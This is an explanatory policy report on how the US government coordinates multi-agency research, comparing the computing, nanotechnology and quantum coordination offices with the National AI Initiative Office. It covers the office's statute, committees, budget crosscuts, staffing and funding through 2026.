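# The US National AI Initiative and its models: federal coordination offices for computing and nanotechnology

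## How the US government coordinates research across agencies

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative is the US government's programme for coordinating the AI research that its agencies fund. Congress created it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which requires a coordination office in the White House, a committee of agency representatives and a committee of outside advisers. Federal agencies had worked under similar arrangements for decades. Computing research has had a coordination office since 1992, under what is now the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD). Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, has the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which received its first funding in fiscal year 2001.

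Such offices are needed because Congress funds research through separate agencies rather than a single research ministry. Each agency spends its money on its own mission: the National Science Foundation (NSF) on basic research, the Department of Energy on energy science and its national laboratories, NASA on space, and the National Institutes of Health on medicine. Blevins and Roan (2023) attribute this division largely to the ad hoc way in which science agencies multiplied during and just after the Second World War, in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. The Office of Naval Research and the Atomic Energy Commission date from 1946, NSF from 1950, and NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, from 1958.

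Separate budgets cause little trouble until several agencies need the same thing. Around 1990, NSF needed fast computer networks to connect universities, the Department of Energy needed them for its laboratories, and NASA and the Pentagon needed them for their own researchers. Each could have built its own network, and the networks might not have worked together. In 1993 the first director of the computing coordination office listed "one national high performance network project" among the government's early achievements. Ackerman, Howe and Masys (2021), in *Don Lindberg, High Performance Computing and Communications, and Telemedicine*, add that there could easily have been four or more. All three worked in the programme and so have reason to view it favourably, but the risk they describe is clear enough from the number of agencies that needed networks.

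### The bodies and their paperwork

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is at the top of the arrangement. Congress created it in 1976 to advise the President on science, and it also works with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget staff, on the research side of the yearly budget proposal. OSTP manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body that President Clinton created by executive order in November 1993. Department heads make up the council, but its subcommittees and working groups do the detailed planning, such as for computer networks. Blevins and Roan explain that officials from OSTP and the agencies generally chair these groups together.

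A multi-agency initiative is a research programme that several agencies carry out under a shared plan, each with its own appropriation. Its interagency committee brings together the people who run the relevant programmes. In the network example, they would compare plans and divide the work. One agency would connect the universities, another would pay for research on fibre optics, and a third would work on standards so that the parts fit together. A coordination office supports the committee, while the agencies provide the research grants. NITRD's office is responsible for supplying technical staff and meeting space, drafting plans and workshop reports, acting as the point of contact for outsiders, and preparing the programme's annual report.

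The initiative also has no research fund. The "NITRD budget" that officials quote is a budget crosscut, a total of what agencies report spending on the topic. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2017) describes how it is put together. Each agency plans its computing research spending as part of its ordinary budget. OMB reviews and revises the request, which goes to Congress in the President's budget. Congress then appropriates money to each agency, and the computing portions are added up to form the crosscut. For fiscal 2017, the requests totaled $4.54 billion, up from an estimated $4.49 billion the year before. That $0.05 billion increase was the net result of increases at some agencies and cuts at others, so it is not evidence that anyone had decided to spend more on computing.

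The total also depends on what agencies choose to count. The law requires each agency to identify the activities that contribute directly to the programme or benefit from it, and "benefit from" is a loose test. A crosscut shows roughly who funds what, but people usually take too little care when they use it to measure national effort.

The crosscut appears in the annual supplement to the President's budget, a report to Congress that describes the initiative's spending and activities. The supplement is the main document outsiders can use to follow an initiative from year to year, but it can come late. NITRD's supplement to the fiscal 2026 request is dated May 8, 2026, more than seven months after that fiscal year began.

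### Computing: a law in 1991, an office in 1992

Federal agencies were already discussing supercomputers with one another before Congress legislated. By 1987, the NSTC's predecessor, the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering and Technology, had a voluntary working group on high-performance computing that met monthly. Congress asked the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1986 to study networks linking supercomputer centres, and OSTP published a research strategy in 1989. OSTP's 1991 *Grand Challenges*, a supplement to the President's fiscal 1992 budget, laid out a joint programme. Between 1988 and 1991, members of Congress introduced seven bills on the subject and committees held ten days of hearings, according to Ackerman and colleagues. Senator Al Gore steered the final bill through Congress.

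The result was the *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991*. In its findings, Congress noted that several agencies already had computing programmes, but that better long-term "coordination, cooperation, and planning" would make them more effective. The Congressional Research Service later went further, writing that no central body existed to ensure such coordination. That slightly understates the role of the 1987 working group, but the agencies had no standing duty to plan together and no one answerable to Congress for the result.

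Congress required the President to run a national programme with stated goals, and the Director of OSTP to coordinate it and report each year. It authorised sums for particular agencies, but those for NSF and NASA came from money "otherwise authorized to be appropriated" to them. NSF's figure, which rose from $213 million for fiscal 1992 to $413 million for fiscal 1996, therefore set aside part of its budget without increasing the total. Howe (2017), who joined the coordination office in 1992, thinks separate funding helped the agencies get along because "they didn't need to fight over one pie since each had its own." But it also limits coordination. If the committee decides that one agency's project matters more than another's, it has no common fund to pay for it.

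The 1991 Act did not create a coordination office, but OSTP set one up the following year. In August 1992 an OSTP official asked Donald Lindberg, director of the National Library of Medicine, to lead it, and he took up the post in September while keeping his old job. The choice made political sense because Lindberg came from none of the four big technology agencies (DARPA, Energy, NASA and NSF), which regarded one another as equals. His agency was a user of computing, which suited a programme that had won support in Congress partly by promising useful applications.

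The tiny office occupied basement rooms at the library. Its staff were detailees, who work on loan while remaining on their home agencies' staff: three from the library, one from NASA and one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lindberg also chaired the interagency committee, whose monthly meetings often drew more than 40 people. Howe recalls that agencies shared their spending plans there each spring, before the President had made them public, because one agency's plans could disrupt another's. This sharing is better evidence that coordination worked than the lack of quarrels she also reports, because people who value a committee have reasons to remember it as harmonious.

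The outside advisory committee that the Act required did not yet exist in those years. Without it, the officials could meet only once with any given private group, so they held one meeting each with software vendors, telecommunications firms and the directors of supercomputer centres. In notes for an April 1993 meeting, which Ackerman and colleagues quote, Lindberg called the government's crosscuts "extremely time consuming". He thought them worth the effort for projects of clear national importance that involved several agencies, but a poor tool for anything less urgent.

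Congress has revised the Act several times since, mostly to keep up with the technology. NITRD lists four amending laws:

| Year | Law | Main change for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Next Generation Internet Research Act | Added research on internet technology |
| 2007 | America COMPETES Act | Required OSTP to divide the programme into subject areas and report spending for each |
| 2014 | Cybersecurity Enhancement Act | Called for a cybersecurity research plan, with agencies working through the programme |
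| 2017 | American Innovation and Competitiveness Act | Renamed the programme NITRD, widened its scope and required strategic plans |

The coordination office had used the new name since July 2005, long before Congress adopted it in the 2017 law. The 2014 law, as it stands in the U.S. Code, already refers to the programme by that name. The 2017 law also repealed the provisions on the research network, a centrepiece of the 1991 Act that the commercial internet had long since overtaken.

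None of these amendments gave the coordination office a section of its own, though Congress came close in 2016. That June, the House took up the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Modernization Act of 2016*, which would have required OSTP to maintain a National Coordination Office with a director and full-time staff, funded by the participating agencies. A version of the bill became law in January 2017 as part of Public Law 114-329, but without the requirement for the office. Section 102, where the House text had placed that requirement, now covers research on "grand challenges", large scientific problems that need advanced computing.

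The 1991 Act, which governs the office's programme, had no provision for the office as amended through December 2022. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2017 that "legislation" recognises the office's role but named no law, so another statute may mention it in passing. A presidential order on the advisory committee assigns duties to the office's director. The order is an executive act, though readers could mistake it for legislation because GovInfo reproduces it among the notes to the U.S. Code.

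The office has lasted more than thirty years without a statute, relying on OSTP's authority and the agencies' willingness to keep supporting it. A similar body can therefore survive without one, but a single case is not enough to tell how much stronger a statute would have made the office.

By 2017, NITRD had eighteen formal member agencies. There was some dispute over whether government should play so large a part in computing research. Supporters cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that firms underinvest in fundamental research because its benefits spread quickly to rivals. They give the example of email, which came out of federally funded research in the 1960s on sharing expensive computers. Critics reply that the government picks winners and losers when it funds research, and that a programme of this size may lead industry to follow the government's research directions.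 These are mainly objections to the spending, which would exist without a coordination office. But coordination could make the problem somewhat worse, since industry can follow one published list of priorities more easily than eighteen.

### Nanotechnology: the office before the law

In the late 1990s, a working group of the National Science and Technology Council began planning a joint nanotechnology programme, and President Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative in his budget for fiscal 2001. The field spanned chemistry, materials science, electronics and medicine, so it did not fall under any single agency. The agencies opened a coordination office in 2001. Like the computing office, the initiative was based only on executive decisions in its first years, before it was written into law.

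The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 put both the nanotechnology initiative and its coordination office into law, which Congress has not done for NITRD. According to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, under the act its director must arrange for the National Research Council, part of the independent National Academies, to review the initiative and must send the results to Congress. By 2020, these reviews were required every four years.

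The nanotechnology office's daily work is much like that of its computing counterpart. Its staff support an NSTC subcommittee, prepare budget and planning documents, and answer outside inquiries. Its director and deputy director are detailees. By late 2020 the office was describing the NNI as a $27 billion initiative involving 20 agencies, though that sum, like the NITRD budget, was never a single fund.

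### AI before the 2020 Act

AI first entered this coordination system as a branch of computing. In 2016 an NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI asked the NITRD committee to draw up a research plan, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* appeared that October. No new office was needed because most of the agencies that funded AI research already met under NITRD, which now includes AI among its subject areas.

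The White House then gave AI higher priority. In 2018 it formed a Select Committee on AI within the NSTC, made up of senior research officials who could speak for their agencies. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative and made the Select Committee responsible for coordinating it. The government issued an updated research plan the same year. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2021) also describes new committees and working groups, a plan for technical standards and numerous hearings in Congress during this period.

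By 2020, AI research had an interagency committee, a published plan and a place in NITRD's reporting, but it had no office of its own and no statute to keep these arrangements in place when administrations changed. The 2020 Act gave it a legal basis and an office, and added the outside advisory committee. OSTP opened the National AI Initiative Office in January 2021, and the existing Select Committee became the interagency committee that the Act required. NITRD kept part of the reporting. For fiscal 2023, as Blevins and Roan note, NITRD and the AI office submitted one joint supplement, which was also meant to meet the AI office's own duty to report to Congress on its budget and programmes.

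## Writing the office and committees into law

Before it legislated for AI, Congress passed the computing law of 1991, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) and the *National Quantum Initiative Act* (2018). The quantum law set up a programme for quantum information science, which uses quantum physics to store, send, measure and compute with information. The AI coordination provisions are sections 5101 to 5105 of the 2020 Act, and the first four appear in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020).

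The AI law began as H.R. 6216, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), which Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced on March 12, 2020. The Senate had its own Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in the same Congress. Neither bill became law by itself. Harris records that Congress instead put the AI provisions into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. By then the text had changed a good deal, mostly to give more attention to defence, security and civil rights.

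The table compares the four laws, with section numbers in brackets. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

| Design choice | Computing (1991, as amended) | Nanotechnology (2003, as amended) | Quantum (2018) | AI (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination office | None | Director and full-time staff (§3(a)) | Director and detailees (§102(a)) | Director and "sufficient staff", including detailees (§5102(a)) |
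| Interagency committee and chairs | None in 1991; since 2017 agencies plan through the NSTC (§101(d)–(e)) | NSTC or a subgroup, no chair named (§2(c)) | NSTC subcommittee; NIST, NSF and Energy chair it jointly (§103) | Committee under the NSTC; OSTP Director and a rotating agency co-chair (§5103(a)–(b)) |
| Advisory committee | President sets it up; reports at least every three years (§101(b)) | President sets it up; reports every four years (§4) | President appoints it; reports at least every two years (§104) | Commerce Secretary appoints it; reports after one year, then at least every three (§5104) |
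| Strategic plan | None in 1991; now required, with updates "as appropriate" (§101(e)) | Every five years (§2(c)(4)) | Two successive five-year plans (§103(e)) | Within two years, then at least every three (§5103(d)(2)) |
| Annual report | With the budget; covers spending and progress (§101(a)) | With the budget; covers spending and progress (§2(d)) | With the budget; covers spending and progress (§103(g)) | Within 90 days after the budget; covers spending (§5103(e)) |
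| Outside review | Advisory committee only (§101(b)) | National Research Council, every four years (§5) | Advisory committee only (§104(d)) | Advisory committee (§5104(d)); separate workforce study (§5105) |
| Funding clause | None for an office; the 1991 sums for agencies are gone (title II) | Agencies share the office's cost (§3(b)); sums for five agencies to fiscal 2008 (§6) | Agencies pay for the office as OSTP's Director determines (§102(c)) | Yearly estimate of the office's costs and each agency's contribution (§5102(c)) |
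| End date | None | None | December 2029, unless the President extends it (§105) | January 1, 2031 (§5101(e)) |

The computing law has the fewest provisions for coordination. As passed in 1991, it included no committee of agencies and no plan. The *American Innovation and Competitiveness Act* amended it in 2017 to add strategic plans and require the agencies to review the programme's structure periodically. The amendments also let the advisory committee report to Congress every three years instead of every two.

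### Section 5101: purposes, limits and an end date

Section 5101 requires the President to establish the initiative and gives it four purposes: to maintain US leadership in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. American leadership was already the stated aim of the computing and quantum laws, and the nanotechnology law listed it among the programme's activities.

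Trustworthy AI, one of the initiative's main goals, is new to this kind of law. In 2003 Congress required research on the ethical, legal and environmental concerns that nanotechnology raised as agencies developed it, including its possible use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" (section 2(b)(10)). The 2020 Act goes beyond studying consequences and makes the trustworthiness of AI systems a goal. It applies this goal to systems in both "the public and private sectors", well beyond those that federal grants pay for. The Act's list of definitions does not include "trustworthy", but section 5301 directs NIST to develop a risk management framework for trustworthy AI, so the term's meaning depends largely on that agency's later work.

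The AI initiative is also linked more closely to defence and intelligence than the earlier programmes were. The nanotechnology law requires coordination with a separate Defense Department programme. The quantum law gives Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence seats on the committee, but its coordination office is the point of contact for "Federal civilian" activities only. The House AI bill also gave both bodies seats, but it left the Defense Secretary out of the "agency heads" through whom the President would carry out the initiative. The final Act drops that exclusion and adds coordination with defence and intelligence as a purpose. By then the text was part of a defence bill, which may explain the change.

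Congress also protected the intelligence agencies. The initiative may not affect intelligence "sources and methods", and nobody working under it may direct an intelligence operation or change how information is classified. The purpose clause calls for civilian and intelligence research to inform each other, but these limits leave the intelligence agencies largely free to decide what they share.

Section 5101 also ends the initiative ten years after January 1, 2021. The computing law has no end date, and many provisions of the nanotechnology law don't either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, although the nanotechnology law authorised agency funding only through fiscal 2008. The quantum law expires, but the President may continue its activities if economic or national security needs require it. The AI Act has no extension clause, so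 Congress must act to keep the initiative going under this law.

The quantum law lists the sections that expire, including those for the office and the advisory committee, while the AI Act ends "the Initiative" without mentioning either body. The AI office and committee would presumably end too, since their duties concern the initiative, but anyone writing a similar law would do better to list the expiring sections, as the quantum law does.

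### Section 5102: the office

Section 5102 of the AI Act requires the Director of OSTP to "establish or designate" the National AI Initiative Office and appoint its director. The nanotechnology law calls for full-time staff, and the quantum law calls for staff on loan from agencies. The AI Act allows a mix of the two and requires only that the staff be sufficient for the work.

The office has four duties, which correspond closely to the four in section 3(a) of the nanotechnology law. It supports the interagency and advisory committees, acts as the point of contact for outsiders, conducts public outreach, and promotes the use of what the initiative produces. Outreach is one of two duties that changed between the House bill and the Act. The bill specified conferences, a public website and publicity for the advisory committee's findings. The Act drops those methods and names civil rights and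 disability rights organisations among the groups the office must reach.

The other change narrowed the office's job. Both the nanotechnology and quantum offices must promote new technologies to industry, including start-ups, as well as to federal agencies. The House bill would have required the same for AI, but the final Act mentions only the federal government. The Act includes no reason for the change, but Congress may have thought that AI companies needed less help finding useful inventions than nanotechnology start-ups did.

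The AI office also lacks the broadest duty in the quantum law, which is to "oversee interagency coordination", partly by encouraging agencies to invite and select research proposals jointly. That duty would give an office some part in deciding which research is funded, even though the agencies keep the money. Under section 5102, the AI office supports the people who coordinate but has no duty to oversee them.

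### Section 5103: the interagency committee

Section 5103 requires an interagency committee under the NSTC. The Director of OSTP co-chairs it with an official the Director chooses from Commerce, NSF or the Energy Department, which rotate yearly. OSTP and agency officials already chaired most NSTC groups together, so the shared chair wrote common practice into law, but the rotation was new. The nanotechnology law names no chair, and the quantum law names NIST, NSF and the Energy Department as joint chairs, but not OSTP.

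The AI arrangement therefore gives the White House more control than the quantum one and prevents any single agency from treating the committee as its own. But it makes continuity harder, because the first strategic plan could take two years, twice as long as an agency's term as co-chair. In practice, the Director and the coordination office would have to keep the work going when the co-chair changed.

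Membership rules became looser as the bill advanced. The House text named eighteen departments, agencies and White House offices that had to send representatives. The Act leaves membership to agreement between the Director of OSTP and the head of each agency, so an agency can decline to join. Section 5102 still refers to staff from the departments and agencies "described in" the membership provision of section 5103, although that provision no longer names any.

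The committee's main product is a strategic plan with goals, priorities and metrics. The plan must cover research priorities, long-term funding for interdisciplinary work, societal issues such as safety and bias, data sets, computing facilities, education, and a network of research institutes. The committee must update it at least every three years, while the current limit for the nanotechnology plan is five years. The U.S. Senate's version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill also called for updates every three years, with a first plan due within twelve months.

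The computing and nanotechnology laws, in their current form, also require each plan to give an expected schedule for its near-term objectives, but Section 5103 does not. Without dates, an outside reader can check whether the agencies did something, but it is harder to tell whether they did it late.

The committee must also propose a coordinated yearly budget to OMB, as its nanotechnology and quantum counterparts do. Under the computing law, the budget process instead starts with the agencies' own requests.

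The annual report is the weakest part of the section. The three older laws all require an analysis of progress towards the programme's goals. The AI report need only contain a summary budget for two fiscal years, spending by six named departments and agencies, and a description of the AI research institutes they have set up. The House bill would also have required spending by every participating agency and an assessment of how agencies were carrying out the strategic plan. Under that bill the report would have gone to two congressional committees, but the final version sends it to fifteen.

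The Act allowed OSTP to "establish or designate" a committee, so it did not have to create a new one. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) already had the Select Committee on AI. Harris dates its creation to May 2018, while the White House's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* dates it to June. The NSTC's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* gives its purpose as advising the council on how to make federal AI research more effective and productive. On January 5, 2021, four days after the Act became law, the committee received a new charter "with a broader scope and membership".

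That speed was possible because the groups doing the work already existed. Harris describes a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, whose members had a say in their agencies' budgets, and a working group of specialists that prepared the research plans. The Act added deadlines, but it is less clear how much it changed the work in those first weeks.

### Sections 5104 and 5105: outside advice

Under the older laws, the President sets up the advisory committee. Section 5104 gives that job to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Director of OSTP and five senior officials responsible for defence, energy, foreign affairs, justice and intelligence. The House bill would have given it to the Secretary of Energy, who would have had to consult only OSTP. Either choice is awkward. Commerce, for example, takes turns co-chairing the interagency committee, and its Secretary appoints the people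 who judge that committee's work.

The 1991 computing law required its advisory committee to assess whether the programme was making progress, needed revision, had the right balance and was helping to maintain US leadership. The AI Act keeps all four questions and expands the list to thirteen subjects. The new subjects include the effects of AI on workers, legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law, and progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the range of tasks people can. A subcommittee on law enforcement must advise on matters such as bias and the use of facial recognition.

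The AI committee must include nonprofit and civil society groups as well as universities and industry, the nanotechnology panel's main sources of members. Federal advisory committees normally end after two years unless the government renews them, but Congress exempts both the AI and computing committees from this rule.

The AI Act does not provide for a regular outside review like the National Research Council's review of the nanotechnology programme. Section 5 of the nanotechnology law requires that review to cover technical results, management, agency funding and the performance of the coordination office. The AI initiative's advisers must address some of the same questions, but they must judge the initiative by metrics that the interagency committee sets. The nanotechnology reviewers also start from the government's metrics, but the law expressly requires them to recommend better ones.

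Section 5105 directs NSF to commission a National Academies study of how AI affects the US workforce now and may affect it later. The nanotechnology law had also ordered one-time studies, on molecular self-assembly and on responsible development, but attached them to its recurring review. The AI workforce study could inform jobs policy, but it would not assess how well the initiative was run.

### How far Congress copied

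The Act's most clearly documented models came from the executive branch. Harris writes that section 5103 "effectively expanded on and codified" the Select Committee, and that section 5101 codified the American AI Initiative of 2019. The Act's coordination provisions do not name any earlier research law as their model, and the nine findings at the start of the House bill do not mention the computing, nanotechnology or quantum programmes. In the legal texts, the only evidence that the drafters used those programmes as models is the similarity between the provisions. A sponsor's speech or a committee report could still show whether they did.

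The House bill closely resembles the quantum law. Both call for interagency planning and coordination of research, development, demonstration and "standards engagement", a phrase missing from the coordination sections of the computing and nanotechnology laws. Both also call for cooperation with "strategic allies". The House bill rotated its second chair among NIST, NSF and Energy, the three bodies that jointly chair the quantum committee. The bill's list of committee members includes all eight from the quantum law in the same order, with DARPA and Commerce inserted among them and further agencies added at the end. These similarities are very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as Johnson introduced the bill less than fifteen months after the quantum law passed.

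Not all of the House bill's language can be traced to the quantum law. The bill required "an assessment of how Federal agencies are implementing the plan", as does section 2(d) of the nanotechnology law. Both texts call for moving results from the laboratory into application "for the benefit of society", and both require a breakdown of spending on research facilities and instruments. The instruction to consider the views of "academic, State, industry, and other appropriate groups", which remains in section 5103 of the AI Act, is older. The same list of groups appears in the computing law of 1991 and again in the nanotechnology law.

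The AI Act defines its office as the "Initiative Office", but the funding provision uses "Initiative Coordination Office", apparently by mistake. The nanotechnology and quantum laws both use "Coordination Office", so the extra word may be left over from an earlier text. This is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

These matches make it very likely that the House drafters consulted the text of the nanotechnology and quantum laws. They do not show that Congress studied how those programmes had performed and chose them as models. Legislative lawyers routinely reuse tested wording, and they can do so without anyone asking whether the earlier programme worked.

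The differences in design also suggest that Congress did not simply copy the earlier laws. The House bill set no end date for the initiative, so the ten-year limit was added later rather than carried over with the quantum law's wording. The final Act omitted several of the borrowed passages, including the duty to assist industry and the assessment of the plan. The committee and much of the language are closer to the quantum law, while the office's four duties and the reporting that the House first proposed are closer to the nanotechnology law. Neither the House bill nor the Act included the nanotechnology law's independent review every four years, which would have been the most useful provision for judging whether the model worked for AI.

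## Giving the office authority, money and staff

The offices that coordinate federal research have no power over the agencies that fund it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed four initiatives in *Federal Research and Development* (December 2022): computing, nanotechnology, quantum science and the U.S. Global Change Research Program, which covers climate. Together these accounted for roughly $14 billion in fiscal 2020, just under 9% of federal research funding. None of their coordination offices sets agencies' priorities or directs their money. Working groups of agency specialists recommend priorities for the coming year, and each agency then sets its own. The AI office was not one of the four, but the 2020 Act gives it no stronger powers.

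Other bodies do have some control. OSTP and OMB send the agencies a yearly memo on research priorities to guide their draft budgets. Congress limits how freely an agency can move money after receiving it. In fiscal 2022, NSF, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services could each move no more than $500,000 between programmes without notifying Congress. An agency that offers in a committee meeting to pay for part of a joint project may therefore have to notify Congress first or wait for the next budget.

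### Who decides what counts

The coordination office has little influence even over the crosscut. OMB first asks agencies for figures. Each agency decides which of its projects belong to the initiative, and its budget office reports the spending to OMB. The coordination office compiles the reports, OSTP officials review them, and the totals appear in the annual supplement.

OSTP officials told GAO that the coordination offices give agencies no feedback on the scope of their programmes, on duplication or on whether spending follows the shared strategy. The offices are missing an opportunity, because few other people see all the figures side by side. In a May 2023 letter to OSTP's director, which Blevins and Roan cite, GAO called for ways to track and evaluate the agencies' joint progress.

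Agencies can differ widely in what spending they report to a programme. The Defense Department reports none to the climate programme. Its officials told GAO that their work was mostly about preparing for climate change and limiting it, which they considered outside the programme's scope, and that the relevant sums were too small to report. The Energy Department reports its quantum research to both the computing and quantum initiatives, so adding the two totals counts some of that money twice.

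An agency can also revise its reported spending for a past year. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) put fiscal 2024 spending by ARPA-H, a health research agency, at $50.6 million, all of it in the AI category. Eighteen months later, the council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) put spending for the same year at $141.9 million across four categories, with $27.2 million under AI. Some difference is normal because the first figure came from enacted appropriations and the second from final ones, but a near-tripling looks more like a change in what the agency decided to count.

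The AI total is less certain than the other figures in the crosscut. For fiscal 2026 the President requested $2.8 billion for AI research. Of that, $1.8 billion is for work that agencies classify as AI. The other $1.0 billion is the AI portion of work they classify under other subjects, such as robotics or data analysis, and each agency must estimate that portion itself.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) accounts for $576 million of those estimates, about a fifth of the AI total. In its largest category, large-scale data, the AI portion works out at 40.3% in each of 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request, so NIH probably applies a fixed percentage instead of reviewing its projects each year. This is a reasonable shortcut, especially for a future year, but the total could miss a real shift towards AI in NIH's data research.

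### What an office costs and who pays

The offices themselves cost little. The table gives agencies' contributions to each office in fiscal 2020, the research spending they reported to each initiative that year, and the office's staff at a later date. The AI figures come from Blevins and Roan, and the rest come from GAO.

| Office | Contributions, fiscal 2020 | Research reported, fiscal 2020 | Staff |
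|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (NITRD) | $4.4 million | $7.15 billion | 1 detailee, 17 contractors (August 2022) |
| Nanotechnology (NNI) | $2.9 million | $3.47 billion | 2 detailees, 12 contractors (September 2022) |
| Quantum | No official budget | $0.65 billion | 5 detailees (August 2022) |
| AI | Not yet open; no budget as of July 2023 | Reported through NITRD | 3 full-time-equivalent detailees (May 2023) |

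NITRD's office cost about 0.06% of the research it coordinated, or roughly $615 for every $1 million that agencies reported. They divide the bill partly according to how much research each has recently reported. NSF reported $1.65 billion in fiscal 2020, about 23% of the total, so a strictly proportional share of the office's costs would have been:

0.23 × $4.4 million ≈ $1.0 million

NSF paid $1.2 million, which was more than its proportional share. The Defense Department also paid more than its share, $1.3 million instead of $1.15 million, and the other agencies together paid about $0.3 million less than theirs. The formula is only partly proportional, so these differences do not mean that anyone miscalculated.

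In principle, this method gives agencies a reason to report less, since a larger figure means a larger bill. But at $615 per million, the charge is probably too small to affect anyone's decision.

The nanotechnology office charges each agency in proportion to its share of the initiative's spending, apparently using figures from an earlier year. NSF paid 29% of the office's costs in fiscal 2020, when it accounted for 19% of reported spending, down from 28% the year before. Emergency money for COVID-19 research nearly doubled the nanotechnology total in 2020, and almost all of the increase went through the health department. Charging on earlier figures is a sensible feature to copy, because it would have kept that one-off increase from changing every agency's bill.

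An office's cost also depends on what Congress asks it to produce. The climate programme reported $2.46 billion in research in fiscal 2020, about a third of NITRD's total, yet its office cost $8.1 million. The programme must publish a national climate assessment every four years, which probably explains much of the difference.

The computing and nanotechnology offices both rely mostly on contractors hired through NSF. Contractors can stay when detailees return to their home agencies, so the offices can keep experienced people without many permanent government posts. But they need a dependable budget to pay for the contracts.

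### The AI office's missing budget

Blevins and Roan found in July 2023 that neither the AI office nor the quantum office had a budget, although both laws expect agencies to contribute. They also found that the joint supplement for fiscal 2023 left out the yearly cost estimate that the AI law requires.

Later supplements also appear to omit estimates of the office's own costs. The fiscal 2025 supplement has budget sections on computing research, AI, the AI research institutes and wireless networks, but none on the office's costs. The six budget tables in the fiscal 2026 supplement do not cover them either. OSTP may have sent the estimates to Congress separately.

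The National AI Advisory Committee, the outside panel that the 2020 Act created, published its first report in May 2023. It found that the office had run for most of its existence on three full-time-equivalent detailees, with "nine advisors in total". The committee warned that without adequate staff and leadership the office could not keep up with its legal duties. It asked the President or Congress to fund at least six full-time permanent staff who knew both AI governance and how the executive branch works.

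An office of six would be small by NITRD's standards. The call for permanent posts is more unusual, since the computing and nanotechnology offices have managed for decades with detailees and contractors. But the committee had good reason to ask for them, because an office with three borrowed employees and no contract staff loses a third of its experience each time one of them returns to their home agency.

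Blevins and Roan set out several options, while allowing that Congress might decide the office already had enough:

- Congress could order agencies to contribute fixed sums from money they already have. Agencies may be reluctant, because the money would come out of their other work.
- It could increase agencies' appropriations and direct the extra money to coordination. This avoids taking money from existing research, but Congress would have to find new money.
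- It could set aside part of OSTP's own appropriation. The difficulty is OSTP's size: for fiscal 2024 the President requested just under $8 million and 42 full-time posts for the whole organisation.
- It could have agencies lend more staff. They would lose those people's work and might hold back senior ones, and a detailee may favour the agency that he or she will return to.

Dividing the existing offices' fiscal 2020 budgets by their 2022 staff gives a cost of roughly $200,000 to $250,000 a person, including the offices' other expenses. At that rate, six people would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million a year, or 15% to 19% of OSTP's request. If agencies contributed at NITRD's rate on the $3.3 billion requested for AI research in fiscal 2025, they would raise about $2 million. Sharing the cost among agencies is therefore the easiest option to defend, and it is close to the arrangement already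 envisioned in the law.

OSTP has also brought in staff on loan from outside organisations such as universities and nonprofits. They offer expertise that OSTP may lack, but they can bring conflicts of interest to an office that helps shape AI research plans. Blevins and Roan cite a 2022 Politico report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had funded a nonprofit that supported the salaries of Biden administration officials, including at least two at OSTP. His organisation Schmidt Futures denied exerting undue influence. Congress could bar staff on loan from policy work, but OSTP might then find it harder to recruit experts.

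### The AI office from 2021 to 2026

OSTP opened the AI office in the last weeks of the first Trump administration. In the launch statement, reprinted in the IEEE Computer Society's *The White House Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office*, the White House presented the office as building on that administration's AI strategy and research institutes. The office stayed open under the next president.

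By November 2024 the office's director was Karen Kornbluh. The National Science and Technology Council's supplement from that month lists two other OSTP officials under the office, both co-chairs of the subcommittee on machine learning and AI. The subcommittee's executive secretary came from NITRD's office, so AI coordination still relied on the older and better-funded organisation for some support.

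The AI office's work is hard to separate from that of the groups around it. Its name appears with NITRD's on the annual supplements for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025. The national AI research plan was updated in 2023, and a report on progress from 2020 to 2024 followed, but the supplement credits both to NITRD's AI working group, the AI subcommittee and the Select Committee. NITRD also built the public directory of federal AI research programmes. A coordination office is supposed to help others produce things, so the lack of credit does not show that the office was idle, but it does make the office easy for a new administration to overlook.

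In January 2025, President Trump ordered a new AI action plan within 180 days. The order, which the legal reference site CustomsMobile reproduces, gave the job to his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. They were to work with his economic and domestic policy assistants, the OMB director and relevant agency heads. The officials listed do not include the AI office's director.

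OSTP led the work on the plan, which the White House released that July, according to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). OSTP was also to oversee how agencies carried it out. The AI office is part of OSTP, so its staff may have helped, but the hearing paper's entry on OSTP names only the parent organisation as the initiative's coordinator. The plan also recommended that OSTP lead an update of the national AI research plan. The next update was due in 2026 under the Act's three-year rule.

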